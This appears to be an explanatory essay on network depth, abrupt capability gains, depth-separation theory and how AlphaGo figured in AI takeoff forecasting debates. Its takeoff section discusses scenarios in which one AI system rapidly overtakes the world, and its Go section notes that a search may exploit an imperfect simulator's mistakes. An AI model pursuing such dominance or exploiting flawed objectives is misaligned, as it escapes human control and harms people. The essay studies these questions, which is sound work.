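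The evidence for a turning point at this width is weak. A difference of 0.033 means that the deeper network gave the right token about 3 percent less probability on average. The loss then fell by nearly as much at 32 layers. Fahim and Karim trained each design only once, and an unlucky run at 24 layers would be enough to produce the pattern. They fixed the seed to remove random variation, but networks of different shapes get different starting weights even from the same seed. They also used the same learning rate for every network and none of the methods developed to stabilise very deep transformers.

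Their larger networks provide better evidence, because the deeper ones were narrower and had about the same number of parameters.

| Layers, about 1.1 billion parameters | Loss | Layers, about 3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.847 | 16 | 2.553 |
| 24 | 2.821 | 24 | 2.534 |
| 48 | 2.839 | 40 | 2.519 |
| 64 | 2.897 | 56 | 2.585 |
| 80 | 2.978 | 72 | 2.681 |

At both sizes, the loss changes little over a wide range of depths, then worsens steadily as depth increases further. At around 7 billion parameters, the loss was also 0.12 lower with 32 layers than with 64, though the deeper network was about 7 percent smaller. Very deep, narrow networks seem to be a poor choice under these training conditions.

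Fahim and Karim recommend never using more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the network's width, and suggest that models such as GPT-3, with 96 layers, are several times too deep. But their own best network at 3 billion parameters had 40 layers and a width of 2,432, for which the rule allows only 19 layers.

The two series with equal parameter counts show no sudden improvement with depth, but they start at 12 and 16 layers and could miss one at shallower depths. The smaller networks show two large drops in loss. At a width of 1,024, the loss fell by 0.28 between 8 and 16 layers, twice as much as between 2 and 8. At a width of 1,536, it fell by 0.30 between 4 and 8 layers, almost twice as much as between 2 and 4. Each network was trained only once, so we can't tell whether these drops are real steps.

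### When more layers help and when they hurt

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss depends on its total number of parameters and hardly at all on how developers arrange them. Fahim and Karim found that shape matters more, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the table above, going from 12 to 48 layers at about 1.1 billion parameters changed the loss by less than 0.03, while nearly tripling the size lowered it by about 0.3.

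Results on single tasks vary much more with depth. Baherwani and colleagues found that one layer was enough to learn the artificial task where each output depends on three input bits, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. They suspect that stacking attention layers makes a single precise pattern harder to find.

In another task, a network saw a row of cells change several times and had to work out which of 64 rules produced the changes before predicting the next row. A one-layer network could not learn this, and every increase in depth lowered the loss and sped up learning. When there was only one possible rule, extra layers did not help. The deeper networks were also larger, because all had the same width, but their size can't explain why the same change helped on one task and ruined performance on another.

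That difference fits a suggestion by Wei and colleagues that a task requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a proportional number of layers. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that small transformers learned to add longer numbers only when they had enough layers. A model's average loss can't reveal such requirements, and Fahim and Karim measured only loss, so their 24-layer network might have been better or worse than the 16-layer one at tasks with many steps.

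### Smooth averages in language and in Go

A sudden gain on one task barely affects the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a skill, and learning it raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1 to 99 percent. The loss on each of them falls by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00046. The difference in average loss between the 16-layer and 24-layer networks was about 70 times as large. Some researchers think the smooth loss curve is the sum of many such drops.

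Go ratings and move-prediction accuracy are averages too, so the fairly even gains that Maddison and colleagues measured could hide a sudden gain in one skill, such as reading ladders. They could have checked by comparing the probability each network gave to the right move in positions that require that skill.

Even so, the averages mean different things in the two fields. A Go program is built to win games, so a steady rise in its rating is steady progress in the ability people care about. People use language models for tasks such as writing a program or solving a problem, and the ability to do such a task can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

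## Why added depth could pay off suddenly or gradually

An extra layer can let a network compute something that would otherwise take an impractical number of units. It can also make good weights easier or harder to find during training. Another theory, which doesn't involve depth, is that sudden gains depend on the number of skills a network has room to learn. The jumps would occur at different points under these explanations, so experiments can help tell the explanations apart.

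### A sawtooth that doubles with every fold

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, demonstrated the power of depth with a function of one number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 1/2 \\ 2(1-x) & \text{if } x > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The function's graph is a single tooth that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls. A network can compute the function by combining two units that replace negative values with zero.

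Applying $f$ to its own output produces two teeth. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $f(x)$ goes from 0 to 1, so $f(f(x))$ traces a whole tooth. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $f(x)$ goes back to 0, so $f(f(x))$ traces a second tooth. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so $k$ applications produce $2^{k-1}$ teeth, or $2^k$ straight pieces.

Adding units to a layer yields far fewer pieces than adding layers. The sum of a curve with $a$ pieces and one with $b$ pieces has at most $a+b$ pieces, while feeding one into the other can give $a \times b$. A network with $L$ layers of $m$ units can therefore produce at most $(2m)^L$ pieces, where depth is the exponent and width affects only the base.

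To turn this into a test, Telgarsky labelled $2^k$ evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1. A curve with $P$ pieces crosses the value one half fewer than $2P$ times, so it splits the points into at most $2P$ runs that all get the same label. In any run of three or more points, at least a third of the labels are wrong. The share of errors is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{4(2m)^L}{2^k}\right)$$

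With $k = 40$ and 16 units per layer, a network with six layers, counting the output, mislabels at least 33 percent of the points, and one with seven mislabels at least 29 percent. The formula doesn't rule out a perfect score for eight or more layers. Eleven layers are certainly enough, because each layer of 16 units can apply $f$ four times, so ten of them make all 40 applications and the eleventh is the output. The critical depth at this width is therefore from 8 to 11 layers. With 128 units per layer, the same reasoning gives a range from 5 to 7, so even this threshold depends on the width.

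*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the argument to inputs of any dimension and to convolutional networks. For every whole number $k$, there is a function that a network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers can compute with only $3k^3 + 12$ units, but an ordinary network with $k$ layers or fewer needs more than $2^k$ units to approximate it even roughly.

### One more layer at a time

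The deep networks in that theorem have far more layers than the shallow ones. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a single extra layer can make an exponential difference. The function in their proof takes the $d$ coordinates of a point and depends almost entirely on the point's distance from the origin.

A network with two hidden layers can easily approximate a function that depends only on a point's distance from the origin. The first layer approximately squares each coordinate, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer computes the function's value from that sum. The width needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of coordinates, $d$. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit responds to position along a single direction, so approximating the function takes a number of units that grows exponentially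 with $d$.

For a decade afterwards, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two larger fixed depths. In August 2026, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every neighbouring pair. For any depth $k$ of at least 2, counting the output layer, there is a function that $k+1$ layers can compute with a width of order $d^4$. With $k$ layers, the average squared error stays above 1/24 unless the width exceeds

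$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$$

For 40 inputs and $k = 5$, that is more than 3 billion units in a layer.

Safran builds each hard function from the one for networks a layer shallower, using the extra layer to make $2^d$ tiny copies of it. A unit in the first layer switches on at a flat boundary, and Safran arranges the copies so that no flat boundary cuts more than $d$ of them. A narrow network therefore leaves most copies uncut. On an uncut copy, the second layer could do everything the first layer does, so the network is effectively one layer shallower and has to compute the earlier hard function. Repeating the argument removes the layers one by one.

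### Functions that training cannot find

These theorems prove that critical depths exist for some functions, but those functions are far from typical. In the sawtooth example with $k = 40$, moving the input by about a trillionth flips the right answer. Safran's functions change slowly, but their inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and rescaling the inputs to a normal range would make the functions change exponentially fast. Safran also found a better-behaved function that separates four layers from three, but only if the shallower network has to reproduce it exactly. Telgarsky noted that functions that benefit this much from depth are quite rare.

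The advantage of depth also depends on how a network's size is measured. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that depth gives little or no advantage for the sawtooth if the measure is the size of the weights instead of the number of units, because the deep network uses few units but needs large weights.

A bigger problem is that a network may have enough layers to compute a function and still never learn it. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce the loss, cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth even in a network deep enough to compute it. More generally, they showed under some technical assumptions that a deep network can learn a family of functions by gradient descent only if three-layer networks of limited size can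 approximate those functions slightly better than a trivial guess.

An earlier paper, *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019), shows how this could turn a sharp threshold into a gradual gain. In its experiments, networks classify points as inside or outside a fractal, a shape whose parts are small copies of the whole. One of the fractals starts as a square. Each of five steps keeps a smaller rectangle in every corner of each remaining piece and discards the rest. Half of the examples lie inside the final shape, and the other half lie in the discarded regions.

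In their construction, two more layers let a network undo one more step. The table shows the error that this guarantees for the best possible network with 40 units per layer.

| Layers | Outside points spread evenly over the five steps | All outside points from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 6 | 30% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

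Both columns use the same fractal and differ only in the mix of examples. If all the outside points come from the last step, accuracy in this construction jumps from chance to perfect between 10 and 12 layers. For a one-dimensional version, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that shallow networks stay close to chance, but also that training in that case fails at any depth once the fractal is detailed enough. With the starting weights, so few of the network's boundaries pass through the fine details that no small adjustment to the weights helps.

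Their experiments mostly agreed. With evenly spread points, deeper networks did better, and a wide five-layer network made almost no errors. As the points moved towards the last step, the best five-layer networks did much worse, except on one fractal where sufficiently wide networks did well on every mix of points. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that a deep network can generally learn a task only if shallow ones can already do part of it. If so, adding layers doesn't help in practice on the tasks with the sharpest theoretical thresholds, and on learnable tasks added depth should often improve performance in stages.

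Trained networks could still improve suddenly with added depth, since a shallow network might do barely better than guessing while a deeper one is nearly perfect. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) describes experiments in which three-layer networks were better than two-layer networks with many more weights at learning to tell whether a point lies inside a ball. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) proves that some functions take exponentially more examples to learn with two layers than with three. But those functions also oscillate rapidly, and how the training procedure affects the gap is still an open question.

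### Deeper networks that trained badly

Before residual connections came into use, adding layers beyond a certain depth often made networks worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It compared the error rates of networks with and without residual connections, which added no parameters in this comparison.

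| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also made more errors on its own training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. It could have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and passing the result unchanged through the other 16, but training didn't find those weights or anything as good. Kaiming He and colleagues doubt that the corrections to the weights became too small as they passed back through the layers, because they checked their size. Training for three times as long didn't solve the problem either.

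The same argument applies to the 24-layer language model that had a higher loss than a 16-layer one of equal width. The deeper model had the capacity to do at least as well, so the problem was probably in its training.

Adding residual connections to the 18-layer network lowered the error by only 0.06 points, and adding layers without them raised it by 0.60, but doing both lowered it by 2.91. The large gain required both the extra layers and a design that let training use them. Someone who compared only the 18-layer plain network with the 34-layer residual one might credit depth alone with a sudden gain. AlphaGo Zero also added layers and residual connections together.

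With the connections in place, He and colleagues could test networks of many depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

| Layers | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The error falls by less and less up to 110 layers, with no sign of a critical depth. The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61 percent. The 1,202-layer network made almost no errors on its training images, so He and colleagues attribute its worse test score to overfitting.

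A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60 percent, and residual connections cut that by more than 50 points. Nearly all of this gain, which could be mistaken for a new ability, only brought the deep network up to the level of a shallow one, since a 20-layer residual network already had an error below 9 percent.

### A thousand skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the theory of skills that Neumann and Gros tested on board games. In the theory, a network learns whole skills in order of how often they are useful, and that frequency falls as a power of the skill's rank. This would explain how single abilities can appear suddenly while average performance improves smoothly.

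Suppose a test draws on 1,000 skills, and every question needs exactly one. The $k$-th most common skill comes up in proportion to $1/k$, and the shares must add up to one, so

$$p_k = \frac{1/k}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx \frac{1}{7.49\,k}$$

The most common skill is needed for 13 percent of the questions, and the hundredth most common for 0.13 percent. If each skill takes up 1,000 parameters, a network with 64,000 parameters learns the 64 most common skills. The last three columns of the table show scores on special tests.

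| Parameters | Skills learned | Average score | Skill 100 only | Skills 50, 100, 200 and 400, one per question | All four skills in every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 32 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 64,000 | 64 | 63% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 128,000 | 128 | 73% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 256,000 | 256 | 82% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 512,000 | 512 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every doubling of size adds about 9 points to the average, because the sum of $1/k$ from $n+1$ to $2n$ is close to $\ln 2$ for all but the smallest $n$. Skill 100 still appears in a single step, at 100,000 parameters. Progress looks steady on a test that spreads its questions over common and rare skills, but a test that needs all the skills at once shows none until the network has learned the rarest one.

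Even the average should rise in visible jumps in very small networks, because the first skill adds 13 points and the second nearly 7. The hundredth adds only 0.13, which is too little to see on a chart.

If frequency falls slightly faster, as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ with $\alpha$ above zero, and there is no end to the list of skills, the loss still to be removed after $n$ skills is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

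Since $n$ grows in proportion to the parameter count, this gives a scaling law with exponent $\alpha$. The amount of training data creates a similar limit. If a network needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, it needs about 75,000 training examples in all to learn skill 100 in the case above.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Average loss fell smoothly as they widened networks with one hidden layer from 10 to 500 units, but each puzzle had a rough width below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The order in which puzzles became solvable was somewhat noisy, possibly because the starting weights influenced which puzzles a network learned. Because the puzzles were designed to be separate skills,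 the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not that it operates in ordinary tasks.

The evidence from language is weaker. Across seven Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, though they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Each size had only one training run, so even the sudden drops could be noise.

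They also tried to count the skills by grouping tokens that would change a model's weights in similar ways during training. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 implied by the model's scaling law. But on the artificial puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1, so it isn't accurate enough to confirm the theory.

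*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar spread of common and rare subtasks from a different model, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. Neumann and Gros also found no sharp line between learned and unlearned positions in their board-game networks.

### Where each explanation puts the jumps

If a network has too few layers to compute the answer, new seeds and longer training won't help, and extra width will help only slowly. The minimum depth should rise when the task needs more steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a transformer can follow a chain of $k$ lookups through a text with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which means 6 layers for 16 lookups and 7 for 32. If an unproved conjecture about parallel computation holds, the depth must grow with the logarithm of $k$ unless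 the network is very wide. A test with chains of one length could therefore show a jump at one depth, while scores on a test with many lengths would improve layer by layer.

The small transformers that learned addition partly fit this pattern, since one layer was not enough at any width. But some three-layer runs succeeded, so the others at that depth must have failed because of training. How much of the board a Go network can use also limits what it can compute, but in that case the ratings did not jump.

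If training is the obstacle, the threshold should move or disappear when researchers change the design, the learning rate or the length of training, and performance may suddenly drop as well as rise as depth increases. Training seems to be the obstacle behind the humanoid's critical depth, since another algorithm found a workable policy with only four layers. In that case, feedback between exploration and learning could have magnified a small training advantage.

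If networks learn whole skills in order of frequency, a jump should come at a certain parameter count, however the parameters are divided between depth and width. That fits the Go result that widening a small network helped at least as much as deepening it, but it doesn't fit the robot result, where networks with eight narrow layers beat networks with four wide layers and far more weights. Researchers could also test the theory by changing only the training data. In the example with 1,000 skills, making skill 400 as common as skill 100 should let a network learn it at about a quarter of the size.

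## AlphaGo as evidence in AI forecasting

Forecasters have mostly used the Go results to study progress over time, not to compare network sizes. They ask whether AlphaGo jumped ahead of the trend, and whether more general AI might make similar jumps. Added depth can't explain much of AlphaGo's rise in 2015 and 2016, because its policy network had 12 hidden layers, as many as the best network of 2014.

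### How readers took the 2014 papers

The Go paper by Maddison and colleagues soon reached LessWrong, an online forum whose readers follow AI closely, in a post titled *Neural networks trained on expert Go games have just made a major leap*. The "leap" was an improvement over earlier programs, and the readers who replied took it calmly. One, who had used convolutional networks in a master's thesis, was not surprised, since such networks suit any problem where position on a grid matters. This reader also welcomed the use of 12 layers, which fitted their own finding that deeper networks were more efficient. Another expected Sutskever to keep breaking records because he had already broken so many. Nobody discussed how strength had changed between the five network sizes or predicted when a program would beat a professional.

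The post also quoted a forecast from the paper by Maddison and colleagues, who wrote that tree search and deep networks both improve with more computation, and that combining them should lead to "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible". Ten months after the paper, AlphaGo, which combined them, beat Fan Hui. The forecast was right about the method, but it gave no date or playing strength, so it doesn't show whether AlphaGo came early.

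### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo

In January 2016, DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long argued that AI could become dangerously powerful very quickly, called the win a sign that little time might remain. He did not see the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov as such a sign. Chess programs win by examining enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves, which works poorly in Go, where strong humans rely on intuition. If neural networks could acquire something like that intuition, he reasoned, human intelligence might not be very complicated. He also cited DeepMind's statement that the win came at least a decade earlier than expected.

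He later argued that progress in technique is a poor guide to progress in performance. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation, "yet it broke trends on Go performance". Nearly all its ingredients already existed, but no earlier program played nearly as well. By the same reasoning, an AI with 19 of the 20 insights needed for general intelligence might have far less than 95 percent of the ability.

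AlphaGo Zero strengthened Yudkowsky's view. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he wrote that the program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it, and that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky had expected this to come from an AI improving itself. Go programs went from never beating professionals to far surpassing them in about two years without such self-improvement, so he concluded that even ordinary research could produce very fast gains.

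Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. That weakens AlphaGo as evidence for his theory in particular, because an event supports a theory most when the theory predicted it and rival theories ruled it out, and his theory had not singled out Go in 2015.

In a discussion of *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning*, a LessWrong reader objected that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people could have said that searching through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. They could have said something similar when Monte Carlo programs reached a strong amateur level at Go. Yudkowsky distinguished Go from chess by the kind of thinking it takes, but the objection still applies to his step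 from one hard game to general intelligence.

Two further questions on Issawiki are whether strength jumped inside DeepMind and how good the second-best design was. DeepMind's tests of reduced versions of AlphaGo partly answer them. Programs that lacked just one of the two networks were much weaker than the full program but still stronger than Crazy Stone, so a chart of published programs leaves out usable designs between the old programs and the finished one.

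### Effort, hardware and an extrapolation from 2011

In early 2016, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy and forecasting, looked at its win over Fan Hui. The president of the British Go Association had called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage thought it was impressive but less sudden than this suggested.

Other programs were already improving fast with neural networks. A version of Darkforest had gained two or three dan grades in a few months and held a stable 5 dan rank on the KGS server. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan there in January 2016, after AlphaGo's match but before the public knew of it, so Zen's developers could not have copied the published design.

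DeepMind had also put in far more effort, with a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on Go. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, more than any Go program on record had used. Brundage pointed out that changing the hardware alone moved AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. Nobody had run AlphaGo and its rivals on the same hardware, which would have been necessary to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

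Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had thought superhuman Go would take about another decade, but some experts expected it sooner. Michael Bowling, who had led work on solving a form of poker, told Brundage early in 2015 that it was at most five years away. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of the time and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage judged that he was off by one year.

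Yamashita's forecast was a striking success for a simple method, but it's easy to overstate. Brundage noted that progress slowed after 2011, so if Yamashita had updated the forecast in early 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate. The size of the error also depends on when one thinks programs passed humans. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts that in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, which would make Yamashita's forecast two years off.

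Forecasts on the website Metaculus provide another measure of surprise. Before the Fan Hui result became public, users gave a median probability of around 30 percent that a program would beat a top human in 2016. Afterwards, the figure rose to 90 percent. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened, so although a 30 percent forecast means the event would not have been a great shock, it doesn't show what forecasters would have thought without that hint.

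### Hanson on simple tools

Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky about sudden AI progress since 2008, accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive advance. He replied that the issue was whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and that success at one task was little evidence that it could.

Hanson argued that computer science has produced many simple tools that beat humans at particular jobs. A sorting program orders a list faster than any person, and linear regression predicts better than people do on some kinds of data. In his view, these tools have not produced general intelligence because most real problems need complicated combinations of them. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He granted that design can matter greatly in a simple tool, but expected it to matter much less in a large, detailed system.

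In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. Two innovations in DeepMind's tests were big by the standards of Go. The residual design and the merging of the policy and value networks each added around 600 rating points. Hanson could reply that these still only improved a tool for one task. However, AlphaGo Zero got better as its developers removed parts and human knowledge, while his argument suggests that a broad system would get better by gaining them.

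Language models have provided much better evidence on this question. A single trained network now writes software, answers medical questions and does advanced mathematics, and most of its skill comes from one general training method. Hanson had estimated in the debate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields. That estimate now looks much too long. His narrower point about Go still holds, because AlphaGo Zero had shown only that the approach worked in a board game.

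### Christiano on investment

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The progress Christiano calls gradual is still very fast. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year.

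He argued that a somewhat worse version of any technology is easier to build and usually has almost as much effect. He therefore expected that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world, a slightly weaker one will already have changed it a great deal. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception.

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed AlphaGo's gains to a lack of earlier investment. He argued that so few people had worked on better Go programs that a well-funded laboratory could make improvements that had been available for some time. In a large industry, he said, competitors would already have made most of them. Yudkowsky thought general AI might instead come from a new idea that few people were pursuing, as the first aeroplane had. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane was not very useful, and that by the time aeroplanes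 mattered, an industry was improving them steadily.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about Go than about whether AI development as a whole would resemble it. Christiano did not accept that AlphaGo was evidence against his view, so he repeatedly asked for a near-term prediction on which they differed. If sudden gains are common wherever investment is low, AlphaGo fits his view as well as Yudkowsky's, and only a sudden gain in a crowded and valuable field would distinguish the two views.

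### How many years early

Christiano also tried to measure the break in the trend, and his estimates varied considerably with the measure he used. He first measured strength in handicap stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui nearly four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, which is almost exactly on trend. The best later version was about 8 stones stronger than that, which he estimated was perhaps six years ahead of the trend.

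Yudkowsky objected that someone could choose a measure after the fact to make past progress look smooth, and that the Elo rating was the obvious measure to use. Christiano replied that he was already using "stone" to mean a fixed rating difference, but he recalculated in rating points. He put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year and the gain since 2012 at about 3,200 points, which meant 16 years of progress in 5, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. He lowered that figure to between 7 and 9 years because at least 2 of the years came from more hardware during play, and because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences between the strongest versions. His final guess, all things considered, was 10 years.

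DeepMind's published ratings allow the same calculation release by release. The table starts from Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929, which programs are assumed to have reached by mid-2012.

| AlphaGo version | Date | Rating | Gain over the previous row | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years ahead, after subtracting elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
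| Match with Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to about 11 years, in line with Christiano's first figure in rating points. But no version was even 5 years ahead of what a forecaster would have expected from the previous one. By AI Impacts' ten-year rule, AlphaGo made no substantial jump at any release, but it would have made one if DeepMind had published nothing before the final version in October 2017. DeepMind's achievement looks more like two years of extremely fast progress than a single leap.

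The first row depends on the period chosen. If programs were still at 1,929 in early 2015, less time had passed since the last data point, and the Fan Hui version was between 5 and 6 years ahead instead of about 3. A forecaster might also have estimated the rate of progress only from the slow years after 2011. At 100 points a year, the same gain would equal 12 years of progress, and it would count as a substantial jump if measured from early 2015.

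Adjusting for hardware can make AlphaGo's jump disappear. Its weakest reported configurations had ratings of around 2,200, only about 270 points above Crazy Stone. At the earlier rate of progress, that gain would have taken less than a year and a half, but it took more than three years. However, those configurations still didn't run on the same equipment as Crazy Stone, and the comparison ignores the computation DeepMind used for training. When Jaime Sevilla and colleagues charted the computation used to train record-setting AI systems, their trend line fitted much better without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Some of the jump in playing strength therefore followed an unusual increase in training computation.

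Measured only by wins against professionals, the change looks abrupt on any hardware. Against a professional rated 3,000, Crazy Stone would be expected to win 0.2 percent of games, the AlphaGo version that played Fan Hui 70 percent, and the version that played Lee Sedol 99 percent. Most of the public, and many experts, judged progress by such wins. Grace finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. Programs rarely entered tournaments in the early years, so the records are too poor to establish how steady progress was over most of that time.

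### Chess and other technologies

Progress in chess is much better documented. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has long rated programs from thousands of games on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the linear trend. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years.

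Even that break was partly due to a change of hardware. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times as much memory, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. A new version of the program Rybka took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists, whose organisers had not changed hardware, also showed big jumps then, so better software accounts for some of the gain. AI Impacts elsewhere dates the break to 2007 and puts its size at a little over five years, which shows how much such figures can vary even with the same rating list.

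The list uses standard hardware, so it leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on a purpose-built machine. The smoothest record of computer chess therefore lacks the field's best-known event. The data also end around the time chess programs began to use neural networks, and Christiano said in 2021 that he would need at least one more data point to see their effect.

The AI Impacts collection of possible jumps in technology covers 21 areas, including chess but not Go. The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of which equalled at least a hundred years. Most were in records too patchy or irregular to judge clearly. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a trend that the researchers judged clear. One was the first nuclear weapons, which advanced the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years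 of earlier progress.

The researchers chose trends they suspected contained jumps, so they regard their count as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. On average, 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large, clear jumps. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that did much to popularize deep learning in 2012, did not count as a ten-year jump, though that finding is based on only two earlier years of competition results.

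Jumps seem to be more common in single features of a product than in measures of how well it serves its purpose. Of 16 trends in a single feature, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Of 6 trends that came close to measuring what a product was for, 2 had a jump that large, and none had a jump of a century. A Go program's rating belongs in the second group. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument that jumps become rarer in the things people work hardest to improve.

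The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic resembles the thresholds in neural networks. A converted bomber made the flight in 1919, which put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but that progress didn't count towards this measure until one could fly far enough to cross. Wins over professionals are a similar measure, since they show none of a program's progress until it is almost good enough to win.

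To estimate how likely a sudden jump to AGI is, AI Impacts starts from the low rate of jumps in other technologies. It finds no convincing argument for a higher rate, though it considers the question open. It would expect more jumps if recent AI had produced at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already tried to improve. People had worked on Go programs since 1968, but whether AlphaGo was a substantial jump depends on the choices described above. AI Impacts also mentions the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with one system, but did not investigate it.

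### What makes Go a special case

Even if AlphaGo was a jump, Go has features that most work lacks. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) lists many of them: nothing happens by chance, both players see everything, and a game takes little compute to simulate and is easy to score. These features were essential to how AlphaGo Zero learned. The paper goes too far in concluding that the huge number of possible moves is the only hard thing about Go, since programmers had also struggled for decades to write programs that could judge who is ahead in a position.

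The rules of Go are exact, so a program can work out the result of any sequence of moves without testing them in the real world. AlphaGo Zero's search relied on this. A program for running a company or treating patients has no perfect simulator. If it learns from an imperfect one, a long search may find plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Self-play also let DeepMind generate as many games as its computers could run. In drug research, one trial can take years, and more computation can't make patients recover faster. A shortage of trial results may therefore limit progress there, even if the network would learn quickly from them.

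A game of Go ends in an undisputed win or loss, which gives training a clear target and forecasters a rating that means roughly the same thing from year to year. Few people would agree on a single score for good management or scientific judgement. Programming and formal mathematics are closer to Go because a computer can run tests on a program or check each step of a proof. Rapid progress in Go was therefore a better guide to those fields than to most others.

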